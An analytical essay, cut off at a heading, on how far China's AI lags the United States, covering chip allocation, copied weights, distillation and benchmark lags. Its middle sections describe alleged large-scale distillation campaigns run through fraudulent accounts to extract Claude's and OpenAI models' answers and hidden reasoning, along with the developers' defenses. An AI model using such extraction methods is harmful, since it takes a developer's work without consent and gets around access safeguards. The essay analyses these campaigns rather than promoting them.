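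The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. This fits neither interpretation well, because somebody close to the leadership takes very powerful AI seriously, but as a danger. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's view.

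Public evidence suggests that the government is more interested in adopting AI than in racing, though some of the companies do appear to be racing. This evidence might not reveal a secret crash program, since a government would be unlikely to disclose one in a five-year plan.

### The American threat assessments

American intelligence agencies, which have access to secret evidence, publish an unclassified summary of their judgments each year. In the 2025 edition, the office that oversees the agencies (ODNI, 2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power" by 2030. It listed smart cities, mass surveillance, health care, scientific research and intelligent weapons as uses of AI China was pursuing. It also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate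 people online.

The 2026 edition calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and states without qualification that China aims to become the global leader by 2030. Its passage on AI describes China using its large talent pool, data and government funding to spread the technology at home and abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI is far more prominent than in the two previous editions, but mentions of disinformation have almost disappeared.

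Neither edition mentions AGI in its passage on Chinese AI. The agencies may have left it out because the assessments mainly cover the next year. Still, these official judgments of China's aims do not support the claim that Beijing is running a crash program to build AGI.

They do not refute it either, because China would want to lead the world by 2030 whether it was racing to AGI or putting AI into every factory. The judgment on Iran was more useful to a forecaster because whether a country is building a bomb has a yes-or-no answer, and later events can show that the analysts were wrong. It is not clear what would show that China had failed to become the "most influential AI power."

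### The case for counting one developer's chips

Even a government that wanted to race could not put every company's chips into one model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which appeared by May 2025, argues that the relevant measure is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the American leaders, not the national total. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, though it gives China 4.8 million elsewhere.

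CSIS compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country does not need as many bombs as its enemy. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, at xAI's site in Memphis. CSIS thought China could already match that and possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. The comparison weakens over time because a small arsenal can keep deterring a larger one, while the number of chips needed to match the leader rises with the leader's training runs. CSIS accepts this, and expects a mix of smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips to fall short if training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030.

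CSIS's total for China was probably too high. It included 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, more than three times as many as ChinaTalk later counted. But its argument about concentration does not depend on the total, as a simple calculation shows. The number of chips available for one training run is

N = S·f·a

S is the national chip stock, f is the share of it that one developer controls, and a is the share of that developer's chips used for the run. The table shows how long the illustrative run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take if S is 1.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. The values of f and a are invented.

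| Developer's share of national stock | 10% of its chips on the run | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 chips, 1,600 days | 27,000 chips, 540 days | 72,000 chips, 200 days |
| 20% | 36,000 chips, 400 days | 108,000 chips, 134 days | 288,000 chips, 50 days |
| 60% | 108,000 chips, 134 days | 324,000 chips, 45 days | 864,000 chips, 17 days |

With the same national stock of chips, the slowest run takes nearly a hundred times as long as the fastest. The table's extreme cases are unlikely, but even for a developer with a fifth of the chips, the time varies eightfold. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute has only a 2.7-fold range. Uncertainty about who controls the chips and how they use them can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the number of chips.

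The table also overstates how useful large pools of chips would be. A developer that gathered 60 percent of China's chips would have a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips in different buildings, and could not easily use them all in one training run.

### Chinese developers' compute in late 2026

Nobody has published reliable figures for how many chips each Chinese developer has, or how it divides them between training models and serving customers, so the evidence on concentration is indirect.

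Alibaba, at least, has the money to buy many chips, but it would have difficulty finding someone who can legally sell them. It spent $7.6 billion on capital projects in one quarter. That is about a fifth of the quarterly average for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, based on the $650 billion that Brookings says the four had announced for 2026. Half of Alibaba's quarterly spending would buy about 200,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, roughly $18,000 per H100e.

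The November rule on rented chips added to that difficulty. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

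CSIS predicted that Beijing would respond to a shortage by centralizing chips in clusters of 100,000 or more. There is little public sign of this so far. Cottier and Bye found that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the compute of the largest American one. If Beijing were steering chips to a chosen developer, one might expect that developer to avoid delays, yet two of the strongest candidates are warning of them. But the new rule is only weeks old, and Beijing may not have had time to react. CSIS also expected China to hide its large clusters, perhaps among aluminum smelters, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that China is centralizing chips.

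Beijing has pursued a different kind of centralization. Since 2022 it has been building a national network to share computing power between regions, somewhat like an electrical grid. CSIS gives the network's 2025 target as 300 exaflops (300 quintillion operations a second), which it converts to only 75,000 H100s, though the figure would be about 300,000 if the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The new Five-Year Plan continues the project as a "nationwide integrated computing network," in the English translation published as Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interprets the plan as an attempt to get more out of the hardware China already has. A shared network helps many users find spare capacity, which is nearly the opposite of reserving 100,000 chips for one model.

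Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the American leaders, by VandeHei's account, without the state visibly pooling chips. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Some of that performance may come from distillation. Even so, CSIS's test, whether one developer can assemble a cluster as large as the leaders', seems too strict for a follower, though it suits the question of whether China could take the lead.

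### Intent and allocation

A rival's intent is easier to judge for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, at least when forecasting general capability. Analysts in the 1950s wrongly thought that several countries wanted nuclear weapons. Alibaba and DeepSeek clearly want better models, since they keep releasing them. What a government would do with a capable model remains uncertain, but its choice affects how dangerous the model is more than when it arrives.

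Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how a rival allocates its chips. Mistakes about allocation distort a forecast less than mistakes about intent. An analyst who overestimates a developer's training chips by half predicts a date that is somewhat too early, while one who misjudges a leader's intentions may predict a bomb that never comes. But allocation can change quickly, which makes it harder to forecast. A company can presumably move chips from serving customers to training within days if they are already in one well-connected cluster. Combining several companies' chips would take longer and would probably need an order from Beijing, so any forecast of a crash program still depends on judging intent.

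The American rental rule may make such an order more likely. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate was in foreign data centers, where Beijing could not reassign it. As Chinese companies lose access to those chips, they will have less compute, but Beijing will be able to reassign a larger share of it.

A forecaster who is unsure whether a rival will concentrate its chips can give two dates. One assumes that companies go on dividing their chips as they do now, and it is closer to a real forecast. The other assumes that the government pools them, and it gives a minimum time, like a nuclear breakout estimate.

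Pooling chips for a crash program would make it harder for Beijing to put AI into 90 percent of the economy, which takes a great many chips for inference. A crash program might therefore cause a shortage of computing power for ordinary customers. In late 2026 such a shortage would be hard to interpret, because American export controls are already causing one.

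## Copied weights and distillation as ways around a shortage of chips

A breakout estimate based on chips can understate a rival's capability because it assumes that the rival develops its model independently. The rival could instead download weights that another company has published, steal weights that a company keeps private, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one.

### Downloading open weights

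Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs chips only for inference, and not many of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, by far the largest open-weight model. Its weights consist of 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could hold the model, and 40 would leave some room for users' conversations. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro smuggling case, 40 would cost about $720,000. The illustrative training run used 2,500 times as many chips.

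People who download a model's weights do not get the data, the full training methods or the experienced staff behind it, so they cannot easily build its successor. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of test scores. A country that has never trained a model can therefore be about four months behind the leaders, at least on tests, if it has a few dozen suitable chips.

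Downloading open weights helps China less than it helps other countries, because the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese. Russia or Iran could reach Moonshot's level in a day by downloading its model, but open weights wouldn't let Moonshot catch up with Anthropic. Within China, a release saves other companies from repeating the training, so how the country's chips are divided among them matters less.

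Developers may stop releasing new open models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, says that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba as leaning toward doing the same. But nobody can recall weights that are already public, so the capability available to every country cannot fall.

### Why stolen secrets did less for bomb programs

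Sastry and colleagues point out that released weights have no obvious nuclear parallel, because a leaked bomb design is useless without fissile material. A closer match would be highly enriched uranium that anyone could duplicate at no cost, which does not exist.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, after mining uranium, building a reactor and separating plutonium. British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test its own until 1952. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but gave up its program in 2003 without enriching any uranium.

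Even with equipment and instructions, a program needs skills that people learn mostly by doing the work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes this argument about biological weapons, whose makers often struggled to reproduce results that others had written down in detail. Scholars disagree about how far it applies to uranium. In a 2014 article in *International Security*, R. Scott Kemp reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries could probably build centrifuges without much foreign help. His evidence suggests that a lack of know-how delays a determined state rather than stopping it.

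A rival that copies a model's weights gets much of the developer's skill with them. Engineers who can run one large model can usually run another, and they do not have to understand how its developer taught it to write software or design experiments. But the weights do not include the skill needed to train a better model, so the rival has to get that some other way.

### Stealing closed weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads open weights, but for a stronger model. Heim told ChinaTalk that training may take tens of thousands of chips, while the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and perhaps some time to adapt it to different hardware. China's 1.5 million H20s would be well suited to running it, since they are better at inference than at training.

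None of the best-known thefts and leaks involved a foreign state taking a leading model. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public message board about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, but the files he took concerned chips and the software for running them in large clusters.

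A lack of public reports of stolen weights would be weak evidence that none had been stolen. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems that hold its models. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, from The New York Times. A company whose weights had been stolen might not know, and if it did, it would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

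Estimates of the risk of theft are mostly expert judgment. RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack in its 2024 report on securing model weights, and thought that no company could yet withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. Heim described the leading developers around the end of 2024 as still mostly normal corporate environments. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Heim, doubted that any organization could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. Companies have since invested heavily in protecting their weights, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Forecasters cannot get a yearly probability of theft from any of this evidence.

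### Copying through the public interface

Distillation does not require access to the weights. The copier sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to predict them word by word. For example, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

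Many companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that they can also train the smaller model on the larger one's internal workings. An outsider gets only the text the larger model produces. The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which American developers now hide or summarize. Copiers also use stronger models to clean their training data and grade their own models' answers.

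A developer that distills another model still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. The resulting model also lacks whatever the teacher model was not queried on, and any skill that a model has to learn through its own trial and error.

### Accusations and replies

OpenAI began to complain about distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later told reviewers of its Nature paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though it had trained the underlying model on web pages that may have included AI-written text. In a memo to American lawmakers quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026), OpenAI still accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work.

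Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese startup, MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
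|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's and more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and saved the answers for training.

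The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because only the American companies have the records. Those companies also compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls. Still, several of the American companies have independently reported similar activity, and the Chinese papers that Reuters found openly describe training on American models' answers.

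Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to questions about their distillation.

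### How much distillation contributes

The amount of text is large enough to matter. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, they would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

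American chips generated that text, so the copier in effect used compute that no count of Chinese chips would include, though the amount is modest. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but suppose, for illustration, that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. It would then perform about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it writes, and generating all of Alibaba's tokens would take 3 to 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, at most about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The copier gains far more from the research and training that went into the teacher.

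Tests on open models give some idea of how much capability carries over. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
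| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold. On a mathematics test the saving was a hundredfold or more, which suggests that a few narrow tests are a poor guide to general ability. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

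Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer nearly match the leaders' general capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. But the leaders' advantage in compute is often more than tenfold. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, since otherwise these competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error." That shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost of asking questions through fraudulent accounts, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. CNAS says that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has the data to do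 this.

People who train models tend to think distillation is becoming less useful. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, explains that copied answers mainly help at the start of post-training, the stage after pretraining, when a model first learns how to approach a new kind of problem. A great deal of work remains after that, much of it reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of the final performance. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the major gains come from reinforcement learning. He adds that Chinese experts could write comparable training data, but that distillation is much cheaper and easier.

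An American official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The published evidence fits their account better. A several-fold saving is substantial, but a developer would still need strong engineers to turn copied answers into Kimi K3.

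### The crackdown of November 2026

American developers' defenses have started to slow some copiers. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Business Times, quotes a person familiar with the matter who attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

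*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Many other Chinese developers are turning to Google's Gemini for the same reason, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A safeguard at one company therefore does limited good while another company's model of similar quality is easier to copy. Developers can also distill from open-weight models, which Lambert thinks may be easier.

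If every leading American developer blocked distillation, the effect on Chinese progress would be the best available measure of how much distillation had contributed. But the rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, in the middle of the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot, which trains on rented foreign chips, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them entirely. Z.ai's model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. If Chinese models are further behind next year, analysts will have trouble telling whether the chip rule or the crackdown was responsible.

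### Why copiers tend to follow

A developer can't copy a model until a rival has built it. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that learned all of a new model's methods on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. It also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. A shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, so this does not show that copying keeps Chinese developers behind.

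Leading developers can make rivals wait longer to copy their best models by restricting access to them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. If all leading developers did this, theft would be the only way to copy their newest models directly.

A developer that distils a rival's model can still overtake the rival. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original in one area if its developer adds enough reinforcement learning there. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, adds that a distilled model is a better starting point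 for building the next model, especially as AI does more of the research.

A shortage of compute also limits what a developer gains from copying a rival's model. Heim estimates that a developer with ten times its competitor's compute in effect has ten times as many AI agents working on its research. With less compute, a follower that had copied the leader's model exactly would still run fewer copies of it, do fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, so it would probably fall behind again over time.

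### Breakout time after copying

Distillation shortens the estimated breakout time, and copied weights nearly eliminate it. If Olmo 3's sixfold saving in data carried over to compute, the illustrative 145-day training run would take 24 days, plus the time needed to collect the teacher model's answers. Copied weights require no training run, so breakout time is the time engineers need to get the model working, which could be days.

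A state could in principle buy or steal enough fissile material for a bomb, but the supplier would no longer have it. Stealing a model leaves the owner's copy intact, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can pass copies to any number of others.

A forecaster can allow for this by adding a chance of sudden success to the estimate. If the weights have a probability q of leaking to the rival in any month, the chance that they leak within m months is

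1 − (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>

Suppose the rival would need 12 months to train its own version, and q is the chance each month that it gets the model through a leak. If q is 2 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that the rival will have the capability sooner through a leak. If q is 5 percent, the chance is 46 percent. Nobody knows the value of q, and it probably changes with the company's security and how badly the rival wants the model. A single breakout date leaves out this risk, however carefully the analyst has counted the chips.

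Once the rival has the weights, the chip count becomes useful again because it limits how many copies the rival can run. If the model were the size of Kimi K3, the 1.8 million H100e estimated to be inside China could hold at most about 50,000 copies. That would constrain a government that wants to automate much of its research or economy, but not one that needs only a single copy to find weaknesses in another country's computer systems.

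## Public model releases and benchmarks as intelligence

An analyst who wants to know what Moonshot can build today can rent its newest model for a few dollars, or download the weights and test it privately. American analysts in the 1940s had no such access to Soviet bombs. Test results reflect the combined effect of Moonshot's chips, its methods and anything it copied, so the analyst does not have to estimate each of these separately. But the results are only as reliable as the tests, and AI models are hard to test well.

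### From a release to a capability lag

The analyst first runs the rival's model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers are known or can be checked automatically. Each benchmark covers one kind of skill, so the analyst combines results from many into a single score, then looks up when the leading country's models first reached that score. The time between that date and the release of the rival's model is the capability lag.

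The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), combines scores with a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results at once. It then rescales them so that a 200-point increase in ability triples a model's odds of solving any given task.

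Epoch AI's index also places models that took different tests on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its data from May 2026 are detailed enough to work out the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model on the index at the time:

| Model | Country | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
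| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | April 23, 2026 | 159.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to score at least 151.6. It came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag is five months.

The five-month figure assumes that the Americans reached 151.6 only when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the American score from about 150 to 153.5. If their ability instead rose steadily between August and November, they passed 151.6 in late September, and the lag is almost seven months.

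The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the lag would be more than eight months, because GPT-5 had passed that score in August 2025. At the top, the lag would be zero, because no American model then on sale scored as high. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this, because most of the models' ranges extend much further above their scores than below, and errors that affect all the models cancel in a comparison.

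Adding new tests also changes old scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by almost two points between Epoch AI's December 2025 and May 2026 data, although the model had not changed. An analyst should therefore take both countries' scores from the same edition of the data.

### The main measurements of the gap

Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months for 2023 to 2025. For 2026, it put the lag of open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, at four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months, or 7 points. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure looks low by comparison, perhaps because the leaders' scores rise in jumps.

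CAISI's figure is about eight months. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center the job of evaluating Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, published a first report on DeepSeek that year, which found it behind the best American models. The eight-month figure comes from tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI fitted trend lines to the leading models of each country, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. A selection of the scores shows where the difference lies:

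| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Finding security flaws (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
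| CAISI's combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

Other organizations report the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, published in April. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, which put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. Bloomberg Intelligence apparently used LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. By October the figure had reportedly fallen to about 3 percent.

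In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time." The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which is owned by Alibaba, and Alibaba had just announced one of the models behind this assessment. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months.

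The highest recent figure comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article from November 27. According to its headline, Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, chip problems and the crackdown on distillation. This is the upper end of a prediction, so it doesn't belong on the same graph as the measured lags.

| Source | Period | Gap | Type of figure |
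|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) | Average, best Chinese against best American models |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points | Average, open-weight against closed models |
| Stanford, via Caixin Global | Early 2026 | 2.7% | Difference in score |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | Distance between trend lines |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% | Difference in score |
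| Chow | July 2026 | Weeks | Journalist's impression after two releases |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Prediction |

News readers could have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's finding in the spring, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* on July 17, 2026.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. A rival's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows by a month every month until the next release. If a developer releases a flagship every six months, each one month behind the leader on its first day, its lag varies between one month and seven, with an average of four. If it releases only one a year, the average rises to seven months, even though each release is as close to the leader as before. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of the testing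 company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China's overall lag varies less than a single developer's, since its companies release models at different times. Trend lines like CAISI's smooth out most of this variation, but they are slow to show a real change of pace.

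### Why a gap can shrink in percent but not in months

Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent and CAISI's figure of eight months both date from the spring of 2026, and both can be right. Test scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so two models that keep improving will end up with similar scores on any fixed test, even if their abilities differ widely.

Under CAISI's formula, the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 solves 96 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.7 percent of the time, a difference of less than 4 points.

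Now imagine a leader whose odds of success on a test double every three months, and a follower who is always exactly six months behind:

| Months since start | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 6 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 12 | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| 18 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

Anyone who tracked only the last column would report that the follower had nearly caught up, but the gap reappears when testers replace the saturated benchmark with a harder one.

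The gap in points also depends on how fast the leader improves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower who stayed seven months behind throughout would have seen the gap almost double. If the leaders slowed down, the gap would shrink even if the follower did nothing differently.

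Another problem with percentages of an index is that the zero is arbitrary. On the day Kimi K2.6 was released, the best American model led it by 6.1 points, or 3.9 percent, on Epoch AI's index. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 instead of 130 and kept everything else the same, the same 6.1-point gap would be 22 percent. A lag in months does not change with the scale, and forecasters need it to predict a date.

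### DeepSeek's release as a test of expectations

When the United States first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, some experts put its lead over China at three years or more, according to Chow. DW cites earlier estimates of up to five years. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had first shown a model of this kind in September 2024, so China was about four months behind with the newest type of AI. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.3 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1, scored 141.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

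The reported training cost caused more excitement than the scores. A month earlier, in its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek had said that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether anyone would need so many chips.

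The $5.6 million covers only part of the cost of developing V3, though many people read it as the whole. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which would have cost far more than $5.6 million. The further training that turned V3 into R1 was cheap, at $294,000 by DeepSeek's later account, but that figure also excludes earlier work on which the training relied.

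R1's compute was low but believable. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in all, about an eighth of the compute used for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later and scored 2.3 points higher. DeepSeek's engineers had been unusually efficient, and the compute needed for a given capability was already falling by several times a year.

R1 was also weaker evidence about export controls than many assumed. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so a company that trained on H800s in 2024 had not yet felt the full effect of the ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo and not money.

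Chip counts would not have misled forecasters, which is the most useful lesson here for breakout estimates. V3's training run needed 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, less than 1 percent of the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought legally. A minimum time calculated from chip counts would have shown that China could train such a model immediately. Observers were surprised because they had doubted Chinese engineers, much as Groves had doubted Soviet industry, and because few people outside the field had read a report that had been public for a month.

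The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that about a week before Kimi K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, then released K3, which was about level with Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was still behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so SemiAnalysis was, strictly speaking, right.

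### How test scores mislead

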